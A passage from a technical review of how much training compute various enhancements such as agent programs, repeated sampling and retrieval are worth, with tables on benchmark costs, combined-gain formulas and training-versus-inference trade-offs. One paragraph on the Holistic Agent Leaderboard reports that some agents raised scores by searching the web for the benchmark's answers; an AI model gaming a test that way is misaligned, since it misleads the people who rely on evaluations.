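Researchers can still convert this difference into training compute by running the simpler program with several models. Suppose a simple program solves 20% of a set of tasks with a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP and 40% with one trained on 10²⁵. A more elaborate program solves 30% with the smaller model. Its gain over the simple program is then 10^(10/20), or about 3.2 times the training compute. The gain could be quite different if measured against another simple program or at another model size.

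### Simple baselines at known cost

Two programs that use the same model can still differ enormously in how often they call it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reran several agent programs on HumanEval and recorded what they paid for the model calls. They compared these programs with three simple baselines:

- **Retry** runs the program that the model has written on the example tests in the problem statement. If it fails, the model tries again, up to five attempts in total.
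- **Warming** does the same but makes the model's output more random on later attempts.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

The table gives the average over five runs of all 164 problems. LDB is a program that debugs code by following its execution, and Reflexion has the model criticise its own failed attempts.

| System | Problems solved (%) | Cost of one full run |
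|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one answer | 73.9 | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2 | $2.45 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3 | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 80.4 | $9.49 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0 | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best elaborate program at less than 40% of its cost. LATS with GPT-4 cost about 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems than GPT-4 did with one answer per problem. Much of the apparent benefit of a complicated method came from extra attempts, as in the budget-matched prompting tests described earlier.

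In the rerun, GPT-3.5 with LATS scores 9 points below plain GPT-4 and costs nearly five times as much, which also reverses the comparison behind the survey's gain of 10. A straight line between the two plain models, with the same guess of a tenfold difference in training compute, gives LATS a gain of about 2.6. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with the June 2023 versions of both models, which are closer to those Zhou and colleagues used. LATS then raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.2% to 77.4%, while plain GPT-4 scored 86.5%, which gives a gain of about 1.6.

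The weaker result is mostly due to a stronger baseline. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought prompting solved 46.9% of the problems. Kapoor and colleagues put the example tests in the prompt and used a slightly modified version of the benchmark. In their tests, plain GPT-3.5 solved about 75%, which left much less room for LATS to improve on it.

Retry and warming had an advantage because they checked programs against tests from the problem statement, while LATS and Reflexion relied partly on tests the model had written, which can be wrong. HumanEval is also easy for GPT-4, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help more on harder programming work, such as fixing bugs in real software projects.

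Dollar costs also measure compute only indirectly. In April 2024, GPT-4's tokens cost 20 times as much as GPT-3.5's, a price that reflects OpenAI's business decisions as well as the compute used. When two systems use the same model, the ratio of their costs is a reasonable estimate of the ratio of their compute. LATS with GPT-3.5 cost about 190 times as much as a single answer, close to the estimate of 168.

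Spending more on an agent program's design can sometimes reduce the cost of each use. Kapoor and colleagues took a program that retrieves documents for HotpotQA questions and searched for shorter prompts and more effective worked examples. With GPT-3.5, the search cost about $2.70 and cut the cost per question by 53%, with similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions.

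*ReflexGrad* (2025) is a more recent attempt to compare agent programs fairly. It introduces a new program and tests it on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, against LATS, Tree of Thoughts and a method in which the model revises its own work. All of them use the same small model, Qwen3-8B, and similar amounts of compute. The new program beats LATS by 2.7 points.

### Current agent benchmarks

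*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), by the same Princeton group and many collaborators, is the widest test that varies the model and the agent program separately. It covers nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same agent program on only two of the nine benchmarks.

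The choice of model can affect cost more than accuracy. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 30% of the tasks, and its smaller o4-mini solved 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

Some agents raised their scores by searching the web for the benchmark and finding its answers. A model without a browser cannot cheat this way, so part of the browser's apparent gain may come from looking up the answers.

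The leaderboard's measurements also contained errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated its results from the published logs. In 70 of 134 runs, the software had counted model calls twice, which doubled the reported cost. One run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 but had cost $74.99. If such an error affected only one of two models in a comparison, a reported fivefold difference in cost could be 2.5-fold or tenfold.

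Liu also found an error in a comparison between two agent programs. TAU-bench Airline is a test in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. Across nine models, a general-purpose program scored 13 points lower than one written specifically for it. But the grader ran only if the conversation ended in certain ways, and the general-purpose program often ended it differently. The grader checked 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the specialised program, and the leaderboard counted the unchecked conversations as failures.

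When Liu graded every conversation by the benchmark's own rules, the general-purpose program's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the two programs tied. The original 13-point gap came from a grading error, so any training-compute estimate based on it would have been wrong. The corrected tie does not prove that the programs are equally good, because most of the increase came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the score rose from 28% to 33%.

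The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings, but by early November 2026 they had not corrected the archived figures.

No current leaderboard has all the data needed to compare many agent programs at equal cost. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, covers 23 programs in 101 combinations with models but lacks detailed costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports costs but has only two programs for each benchmark the paper studied.

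Filling this gap would be expensive. Running one agent on eight of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800, and a single benchmark can cost up to $2,829 with the most expensive models. At the median price, testing 23 programs with nine models would cost about $166,000. To convert the results into training compute, researchers would also need the amount of compute used to train each model, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models.

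## Adding several enhancements into one total

Most deployed systems combine several enhancements. One system may search the web, reason step by step, write several answers and choose among them. In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues made a first attempt to combine the separate estimates into one total and work out how fast it grows each year. They did this for SaferAI, an organisation that works on quantitative risk assessments of advanced AI models.

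The total matters most for models developers no longer control. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a thief copies them, anyone who has them can keep adding new techniques, so a risk assessment has to estimate what the same model will be able to do with techniques developed over the next few years. Overall AI progress is a poor guide to this because it also includes better models.

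### The "average task"

Lifland and colleagues took most of their estimates from Davidson and colleagues' survey and added a few techniques, mostly agent programs. Because gains vary so much between benchmarks, they adjusted each estimate to a hypothetical average task.

They considered the five kinds of test most relevant to risk: question answering, common-sense reasoning, maths, coding and collections of mixed benchmarks. As a rough rule, they counted a fifth of a technique's gain if it helped with only one kind, and two-fifths if it helped with two. They put WebGPT's gain at 20 for question answering and assumed it had some use elsewhere, so they counted its gain as 20 × 2/5, or 8.

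This rule doesn't work for multipliers. A technique with a gain of 4 on one of the five kinds of task and no effect on the others should average more than 1, but the rule gives it 0.8, as if it made performance worse. A geometric mean would be more consistent, since the method later multiplies the gains together. If WebGPT has a gain of 20 on two kinds of task and 1 on the other three, its geometric mean is 20^(2/5), or about 3.3.

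For most techniques, Lifland and colleagues relied on judgement instead. They assigned a gain of 3 to chain-of-thought prompting, between the 9 from PaLM and the roughly 1.5 from later models. They assigned a gain of 26 to worked examples in the prompt, using the figure for SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, although six of their other estimates for this technique were only 1 to 2.

A more basic problem is that the gain on an average task can differ from the gain on a particular one. A verifier trained on school maths doesn't help with a question about history, so a total that includes every technique may not apply to any real task. Lifland and colleagues conclude that anyone worried about a specific domain should study benchmarks from that domain.

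### From separate gains to a total

Lifland and colleagues then discounted each technique for its overlap with earlier ones in the same category. They multiplied the new gain by the running total, but first raised the smaller of the two numbers to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 means the gains multiply in full, and a power of 0 means the smaller one adds nothing.

Toolformer, for example, had an estimated gain of 7 but overlapped with WebGPT, so its gain was raised to the power of 0.3. This increased the total for tools from 9 to 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16. The gain from voting was raised to the power of 0.9 because voting was thought to overlap little with other ways of choosing an answer.

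They then sorted the five category totals from highest to lowest, C₀ to C₄, and combined them:

Total = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.1296

The largest category counts in full, and each smaller one counts for less because its power is 0.6 times the one before. The table shows this calculation for the final category totals.

| Category | Gain | Power | Factor in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
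| Data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Answer selection | 161 | 0.6 | 21.1 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Agent programs | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.1296 | 1.4 |

The total is about 46,000. Simply multiplying the five gains would give about 860 million.

Even the lower figure is hard to believe. It implies that GPT-3, with the techniques available by late 2023, could match a plain model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 700 times GPT-4's estimated training compute. Lifland and colleagues themselves doubt that enhancements could ever bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming.

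The total also depends on an unexplained entry. The running total for data jumps from 30 to 134 at a method in which a model writes its own coding puzzles to train on. But Lifland and colleagues gave that method a power of 0, so it should not have changed the total. Without the jump, the data category would end at about 38 and the overall total would be about 19,000.

### The yearly rate

Lifland and colleagues applied the formula to the techniques available at successive dates and fitted a straight line to the results. The total grew by about one order of magnitude a year.

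They chose the constant 0.6 by weighing arguments for and against overlap and checking whether a few combinations looked reasonable. They also tried other values they considered defensible. The table gives their yearly rates beside the final total each constant produces.

| Constant | Final total | Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 | 6 |
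| 0.6 | 46,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 | 40 |

For a stolen model, the lowest rate over two years would be equivalent to about 16 times the original training compute, and the highest to about 1,600 times.

### When gains multiply

Suppose technique A makes a model trained with compute C as good as a plain model trained with a × C, and that adding technique B then improves the model as much as training it with b times the compute. The combined gain is a × b if A still gives a factor of a at compute b × C. Researchers also have to measure b with A in place, but most papers compare each technique with a simpler baseline.

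A combined gain is hard to check, as InstructGPT shows. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then training it further on human preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the demonstrations improved instruction following by a gain above 30 and the preferences by a further gain above 130, and multiplied the two to get 3,900. But the largest GPT-3 in the comparison was only about 130 times the size of the smallest, so the experiment could not show how a plain model with 3,900 times the compute would perform.

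Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several techniques on the same task would usually give a much smaller gain than the product of their individual gains. They couldn't check this because they found too few studies that tested techniques both separately and together.

Lifland and colleagues found one apparent exception on HotpotQA, where they estimated a gain of about 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and 1,850 for both together, slightly more than the product of 1,600. However, the 400 matches the survey's estimate, which compares LATS with ReAct. If Lifland and colleagues used the same comparison, the baseline for LATS already included ReAct, and the two gains would multiply because of how they were measured.

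### Experiments on a fixed model

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) later measured two enhancements singly and together in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a search system that retrieves relevant documents and a small model that ranks them, and tested this on MMLU exam questions with and without majority voting. To convert the scores into training compute, they trained five plain models of increasing size and fitted an S-curve to those models' results.

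| Method | MMLU score (%) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 71.6 | 1 |
| Voting | 75.3 | 2.1 |
| Retrieval | 77.7 | 3.6 |
| Retrieval and voting | 81.0 | 8.1 |

The two gains multiply to about 7.5, and the combination did slightly better than that. The SaferAI formula would have given 5.6. In percentage points, though, the combination added 9.4, slightly less than the separate improvements' total of 9.8. The two measures differ because the S-curve flattens towards the top.

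Retrieval and voting also combined well on other tests. On MATH-500, voting alone added 7.2 points, retrieval alone added 8.1, and the two together added 15.6. This may be because they correct different errors, with retrieval supplying missing information and voting removing some random mistakes.

The conversion for the combined system is less certain than the scores. The largest plain model scored 76.3%, so the gain of 8.1 depends on extending the curve beyond the data. Llama was also trained on far more text for its size than the models used to fit the curve, although Fang and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates too low. Among their own models, the gain from retrieval also fell with scale, from 7.2 for one trained with 1.9 × 10²² FLOP to 2.9 for one trained with 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

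Other combinations work less well. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: planning, tools, memory, reasoning instructions and self-criticism. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, tools alone scored 0.233 and all five components scored 0.177, on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer. On GSM8K, the best combination had three components and solved 43% of the problems, compared with 24% for all five.

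The SaferAI formula can't represent this result, because any category with a gain above 1 raises the total. But Liu's agents were weak. In Pushkin and colleagues' tests, the same Llama model solved 67% of GSM8K when given only the question, so Liu's components may have interfered more than well-designed ones would. The problem also almost disappeared with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model whose HotpotQA scores with one to five components were within 0.25 percentage points of each other.

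Some components help more together than separately. *Harness^2* (2026) describes an agent program that raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on a set of coding, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing its improved prompts lowered the score by 1.5 points, removing its stored skills by 5.3, and removing its scripts by 3.7. These losses add up to 10.5 points, more than the 8.4-point improvement, which suggests that part of the gain depends on having several components together. But the remaining components were not adjusted after each removal, so the losses may overstate how much each component is needed.

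A discount for overlap worked out on one model may be wrong for another. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the parts of a coding agent across four models. An explicit task plan helped weaker models solve more problems, at extra cost. For stronger models, it mainly reduced cost and barely changed accuracy.

An experiment by METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives a rough check on the SaferAI total. METR built increasingly capable agents around GPT-4 and tested them on 195 tasks. The raw model in a simple agent solved 5%. OpenAI's own post-training raised this to 30%, and METR's better tools, prompts and action selection raised it to 38%, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

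METR found that OpenAI's post-training added about 26 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate agent. If GPT-4 had ten times GPT-3.5's training compute, the full 33-point increase is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(33/26), or about 19. METR's own additions are equivalent to only about doubling it.

This is far below 46,000, but the comparison is loose. METR tried only some of the available techniques, and its simplest agent could already run code, so the result leaves out the value of that tool. METR also expected further improvement to be possible.

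### Inference budgets and raw performance

Lifland and colleagues did not hold inference compute constant, which they thought inflated their yearly rate. Agent programs in particular used more compute over time, so part of the apparent progress came from the extra compute. They expected techniques missing from their list to roughly offset this inflation, but had no data to show it.

The total was meant to describe the best combination that someone could afford to run, with each enhancement using at most 100 times the original inference compute. Two of the enhancements exceed this limit even alone, since the verifier uses 200 times the original compute and LATS uses about 160 times. A system that used LATS to write each of the verifier's 100 candidate answers would need about 16,000 times the compute of one plain answer, not counting the compute to check them.

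A fixed budget avoids this problem. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) considers an attacker with only 8 GPU-hours (eight hours on one AI chip, or the equivalent). The attacker can use them to draw more samples, refine the prompt, train the model further or redesign the agent program. The assessment measures how much the agent improves at its tasks, without converting the gain into training compute.

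Lifland and colleagues also came to favour forecasting raw performance. They call their parameters educated guesses, ask readers not to take the yearly rate too seriously, and say the existing data are insufficient. As a next step, they proposed running different combinations of enhancements on the same model and tracking the scores directly. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland later worked, took a similar approach in 2026. It thought the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding was METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, counted in the time the task takes a human.

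They still saw some value in the compute-equivalent gain for small changes. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, for example, voting scored 75.3%, which lies between the scores of two plain models they had trained, so the gain of 2.1 needs no extrapolation. It also allows a comparison with a larger training run, which the 3.7-point improvement on MMLU alone would not.

The comparison becomes hard to interpret when it spans a factor of thousands. A developer with 46,000 times the compute would change the data, the design and the training method rather than train an old model the same way on more chips. A baseline that keeps the old method may hardly improve with more compute, which inflates the total. If the baseline allows new methods, the total depends on which ones are counted as ordinary scaling.

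## How much inference compute replaces how much training compute

A compute-equivalent gain measures the value of an enhancement in training compute, with its inference compute listed separately. A graph can show both, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per use on the vertical axis, each on a logarithmic scale. The combinations that reach a given score form an equal-performance curve, which slopes downwards because a model trained with more compute needs less inference compute to reach that score. The steepness of the curve is the exchange rate, meaning how many orders of magnitude of extra inference compute make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

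### Curves for a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured trade-off curves between training and inference compute for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The paper used AlphaZero, which trains a neural network to play a game by having it play against itself. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide its search through a tree of possible continuations, and a larger tree takes more inference compute.

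Jones trained about 200 networks on boards of different sizes and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The networks trained with search trees of 64 positions, but on the 9 × 9 board Jones tested snapshots with trees of 1 to 512 positions. At equal playing strength, ten times the training compute cut the inference compute needed by a factor of about 15, or 10^1.18. Each order of magnitude of training compute therefore replaced about 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute.

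Training and inference compute can replace each other only within a limited range. A search tree must contain at least one position, so once it is that small, extra training saves no inference compute. A snapshot's strength also levels off as its tree grows, so eventually no amount of search makes up for missing training. Equal-performance curves therefore look like an L with a sloping corner, and the exchange rate applies only along that slope.

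Jones had thought inference compute was much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that it could replace training compute so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

An exchange rate between training and inference compute compares multiples, which can represent very different amounts of compute. As an illustration, suppose Jones's rate held for GPT-3. Increasing training compute tenfold would add 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 15-fold increase in inference compute that replaces it would add 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to a 500-token exchange, so the extra inference would equal the extra training only after more than a billion exchanges.

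### Exchange rates by technique

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated the range over which several techniques can trade training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates, which the table gives in orders of magnitude. The last column is the inference span divided by the training span, so it is an average over the whole range.

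| Technique | Largest span in training compute | Largest span in inference compute | Average exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Overtraining and pruning use extra training compute to reduce the inference compute needed for each answer. An overtrained model is smaller than usual for its training compute and learns from more text. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. Tree search and repeated sampling use extra inference compute to get more from a model that took less compute to train. Villalobos and Atkinson gave no span for chain-of-thought prompting, which a user usually either applies or doesn't.

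Their rule of thumb is that saving about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute requires somewhat more than one extra order of magnitude of the other. This can hold in both directions if the tradeoff curve bends, so that each further saving of one kind of compute requires a larger increase in the other. It cannot hold on a straight line, because if saving one order of magnitude of training compute always took 1.2 orders of inference compute, saving one order of inference compute would take only about 0.8 orders of training compute.

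In the special case where a test suite or proof checker can easily pick out the right sample, a developer may be able to use a thousand times less training compute in exchange for a million times more inference compute per problem. False positives would make the achievable trade smaller because they limit accuracy, as described earlier.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson suggests that increasing inference compute by one order of magnitude often helps as much as increasing training compute by 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude. Replacing one order of magnitude of training compute would therefore often take 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference compute, which fits every technique in the table except overtraining. This range applies to current margins and can change as they do.

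### How the price rises with the score

The AlphaCode results given earlier are enough to trace part of a curve. The 9-billion-parameter model took about 17 times as much training compute as the 1-billion-parameter model, by the 6 × N × D rule. The next table compares how many programs each model must generate per problem to reach the same solve rate when the system chooses at random among those that pass the example tests. Sample counts that are not powers of ten are rounded and come from linear interpolation between measured scores.

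| Problems solved (%) | Programs, 9 billion parameters | Programs, 1 billion parameters | Inference compute of the smaller model, relative to the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.9 | 1,000 | 8,300 | 1.05 times |
| 22.6 | 10,000 | 260,000 | 3.2 times |
| 24.2 | 23,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.6 times |
| 27.1 | 100,000 | not reached with 1,000,000 | |

At 16.9%, the smaller model uses 17 times less training compute than the larger one and almost no extra inference compute, because it needs eight times as many programs but each takes about an eighth of the compute. At 24.2%, it needs 5.6 times as much inference compute as the larger model, and it does not reach 27.1% within a million programs. Saving one order of magnitude of training compute therefore takes almost no extra inference compute at 16.9% and 0.6 orders of magnitude more at 24.2%.

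Li and colleagues likewise found that their larger models gain more points from each tenfold increase in samples. A developer who wants a high score can therefore replace less training compute with sampling than one who wants a modest score.

### The break-even number of uses

Which end of a curve is cheaper depends on how often people use the model:

Total compute = training compute + number of uses × inference compute per use

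A small model that relies on heavy sampling starts with a lower total and loses part of its lead with every use. The two totals meet at

Number of uses = (T_large − T_small) / (i_small − i_large)

where T is a model's training compute and i is its inference compute per use.

AlphaCode's smallest model, sampling a million programs per problem, beat the 9-billion-parameter model sampling a thousand. Training took 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the small model and 6.5 × 10²² FLOP for the large one. If each program is 500 tokens long, the small model uses 2 × 284 million × 500 × 1 million, or 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, per problem, and the large model uses 8.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The two models use the same total compute, counting training and inference, at about 235,000 problems.

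The small model's total compute is about a hundredth of the large model's for the 117 problems in AlphaCode's validation set, but nearly four times the large model's for a million problems.

The break-even point depends on the assumed program length. It falls to about 153,000 problems if each program is 768 tokens long, the most AlphaCode could write. The calculation also leaves out the compute for reading each problem. However, the small model did better than the large one, so it could have matched the large model with fewer than a million programs, which would raise the break-even point.

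### Equal spending on training and inference

A third system may need less total compute than either of these two. Epoch AI works out which split between training and inference compute minimizes the total for a developer who knows how much people will use the model. Inference compute here means the total over all uses.

Suppose a developer can use ten times as much training compute to get the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute. A plan with 1 unit of training and 100 units of inference uses 101 units in total. Increasing training to 10 units reduces inference to 10, for a total of 20. Increasing training to 100 units reduces inference to 1, which brings the total back to 101.

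For other exchange rates, let β orders of training trade for α orders of inference. Moving a distance t along the curve changes the total to

T × 10^(−βt) + I × 10^(αt)

If the starting point already uses the least total compute, a tiny shift between training and inference in either direction must leave the total unchanged. This requires βT = αI, so training should take a share α / (α + β) of all compute. That share is 55% at Jones's rate of 1.2 and two-thirds at the rate of 2 for checking that takes little compute. One kind of compute would be at least ten times the other only if the exchange rate were at least 10 or at most 0.1, and none of the averages in the table by technique is near either value.

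AlphaCode fits this argument well. At the break-even point of 235,000 problems, the small and large models each use about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP in total. Inference accounts for 99% of the small model's compute, while training accounts for 97% of the large model's. The 1-billion-parameter model can match the large model's 16.9% by sampling 8,300 programs per problem. This takes 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, an eleventh as much, and about 65% of it is training.

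Epoch AI also compares the result with OpenAI's operations when the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens with it, so a year of inference used close to the compute of such a training run. The comparison is only weak support for the result because the figures are rough, predate reasoning models and ignore differences between the models in use.

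The argument holds only if the developer can still trade training compute for inference compute. If a developer has already overtrained and pruned the model as far as is useful, inference compute can grow to many times the training compute, and nothing on the training side will reduce it. Developers also have to guess future demand. Compute bought later is usually cheaper, which favours inference.

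### Experiments at equal total compute

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared a small model and a large one on the MATH benchmark, giving each the same total budget for training and inference compute. The small model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and the large one had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training data.

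The large model gave one answer per question. The small model used its extra inference compute either to search for better solutions, guided by a verifier that scored each step of its reasoning, or to revise its answers repeatedly, using a version fine-tuned to correct itself. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the small model solved them, and chose the best way to divide the budget at each level.

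How much extra inference the small model can afford depends on R, the number of tokens people will generate with the model divided by the number in its training data. For a model M times larger, the small model's inference compute can grow by a factor of

M + (3/2) × (M − 1) / R

The M accounts for the large model using more compute per answer, and the rest is the saved training compute divided across all uses. The 3/2 is the compute per training token, 6N, divided by the compute per generated token, which is 4N because the verifier doubles the usual 2N.

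The table shows three of the comparisons. The last two columns give the small model's accuracy relative to the large model's.

| Questions | R | Inference multiple for the small model | Revisions | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.08 | 258 | +21.6% | +19.1% |
| Medium | 0.40 | 63 | +3.5% | −35.6% |
| Hard | 11 | 16 | −37.2% | −52.9% |

The larger model is the better choice when questions are hard or when the model is used heavily. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no search method made meaningful progress at any compute budget, so more inference compute could not replace the training compute that the small model lacked.

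OpenAI's numbers in Epoch AI's example give an R of about 3.6, between the two higher values here. At that R, the small model would get about 19 times its usual inference compute, which is much closer to the least favourable case than to the most favourable.

The design favors the small model. Snell and colleagues used 2,048 samples per question to sort the questions by difficulty, but left these samples out of the budget. They also gave the large model no extra inference, although a vote over a few samples would probably have raised its score. The comparison therefore shows when a small model with a lot of inference beats a large model without extra inference, but not how best to use a given budget.

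### Training a model that will answer many times

The developers of most of these models had not designed them for repeated sampling. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what a developer should train if it knows in advance how many samples it can afford. Their Train-to-Test scaling laws, published in April 2026, choose the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of samples k together, within two budgets:

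- 6 × N × D for training
- 2 × N × k for inference, per token of answer

Halving the size of the model makes room for twice the text and twice the samples. To weigh these against the loss of size, Roberts and colleagues fitted this formula for the error on a task:

E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

E is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used. Each of the other terms shrinks as the model, the training data or the number of samples grows. A second formula predicts coverage directly and allows for some questions being harder than others. The data came from testing 106 models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight tasks.

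Both formulas recommend much smaller models and much more text than the usual guide of about 20 training tokens per parameter, from DeepMind's Chinchilla work. To check this, Roberts and colleagues trained 21 heavily overtrained models. Formulas fitted to the other 85 models predicted the results of these 21 with relative errors of 2.8% and 8.4%.

The next table compares the best overtrained model with the best conventional one on four tasks. Every model had the same training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the same inference budget, so smaller models drew more samples.

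| Task | Overtrained model: coverage (%) | Size and samples | Conventional model: coverage (%) | Size and samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9 | 37 million, 27 | 27.3 | 455 million, 2 |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9 | 37 million, 27 | 18.4 | 901 million, 1 |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6 | 84 million, 12 | 5.8 | 901 million, 1 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.14 | 149 million, 7 | 0.07 | 611 million, 2 |

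LAMBADA is the fairest comparison because the 455-million-parameter model was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, close to the usual guideline. The budget allows only about 5 tokens per parameter for a 901-million-parameter model, and the 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 3,100.

Overtraining and repeated sampling thus work well together. But these scores measure coverage, so the advantage carries over in full only to tasks with an exact checker. The overtrained models still scored higher after fine-tuning on all three tasks tested. On SciQ, a set of science questions, fine-tuning raised the best overtrained model's score from 1.2% to 66.8% and the best conventional model's from 0.22% to 57.6%. Roberts and colleagues extend their recommendations to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 400,000 times the largest they tested, and no evidence at that scale supports the exact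 ratios.

Developers already overtrain because small models are cheaper to run. Google trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 per parameter. For such models, developers may already have used up much of the overtraining range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated.

Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, propose a different saving: keep the size of the model, stop training early and make up the difference with more samples. Suppose training stops after a fraction r of the planned compute, and each answer then takes λ times the usual inference compute. By the 6N and 2N rules, stopping early saves compute overall until the number of tokens served reaches

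3 × (1 − r) / (λ − 1) × planned training tokens

Amer and colleagues use 6 instead of the 3 because they assume that a training token takes six times as much compute as an inference token. The usual rules put the ratio at three, which halves their limits. For a model that stops training at 40% of a planned 3 trillion tokens and uses eight times the inference compute, the limit falls from about 1.5 trillion tokens to about 0.8 trillion.

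Their largest saving comes from TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. A version with 92% less training matched the finished model on HumanEval, again measured by coverage, when it had eight attempts and the finished model had one. Eight attempts take eight times the inference compute, so the extra inference would use up the training saving once users had received about 40% as many tokens as the full training run would have read.

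### Exchange rates in released models

All these experiments used older or very small models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026), Ruiloba Portilla looked for the trade-off between training and inference compute in commercial and open models already on the market, to see whether limits on training compute could still work. The analysis combines benchmark results from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It groups models by training compute and number of tokens generated, then averages the ten best scores in each group.

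On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP scored 70% using 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the same score. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference replace one order of magnitude of training, and calls this consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson. But the token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Rounding can't explain the difference, because 1.4 orders of magnitude would require 2.8 million tokens.

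Both numbers are ratios of tokens, which equal ratios of compute only if both models use the same number of parameters per token. A model trained with less compute is often smaller, so it uses less compute per token. In the AlphaCode comparison, the small model generated a thousand times as many tokens as the larger one but used only 33 times the compute.

What the factor of 14.4 means in compute depends on where the larger model's extra training went:

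| Difference between the two models | Ratio of inference compute | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, ten times the data | 14.4 | 1.2 |
| Parameters per token differ by 1.4 times | 10 | 1.0 |
| Training increase split evenly between size and data | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Ten times the size, same data | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The 1.4-fold difference comes from OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. They use 3.6 and 5.1 billion parameters per token, although the larger took nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that token counts only approximate compute. The analysis doesn't give the sizes of the models behind the GPQA figures, so the rate measured in compute could be anywhere in this range.

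The differences in training compute are also uncertain. Each group covers half an order of magnitude, so models from groups one order apart may differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. For most closed models, training compute is itself an estimate with a wide margin of error.

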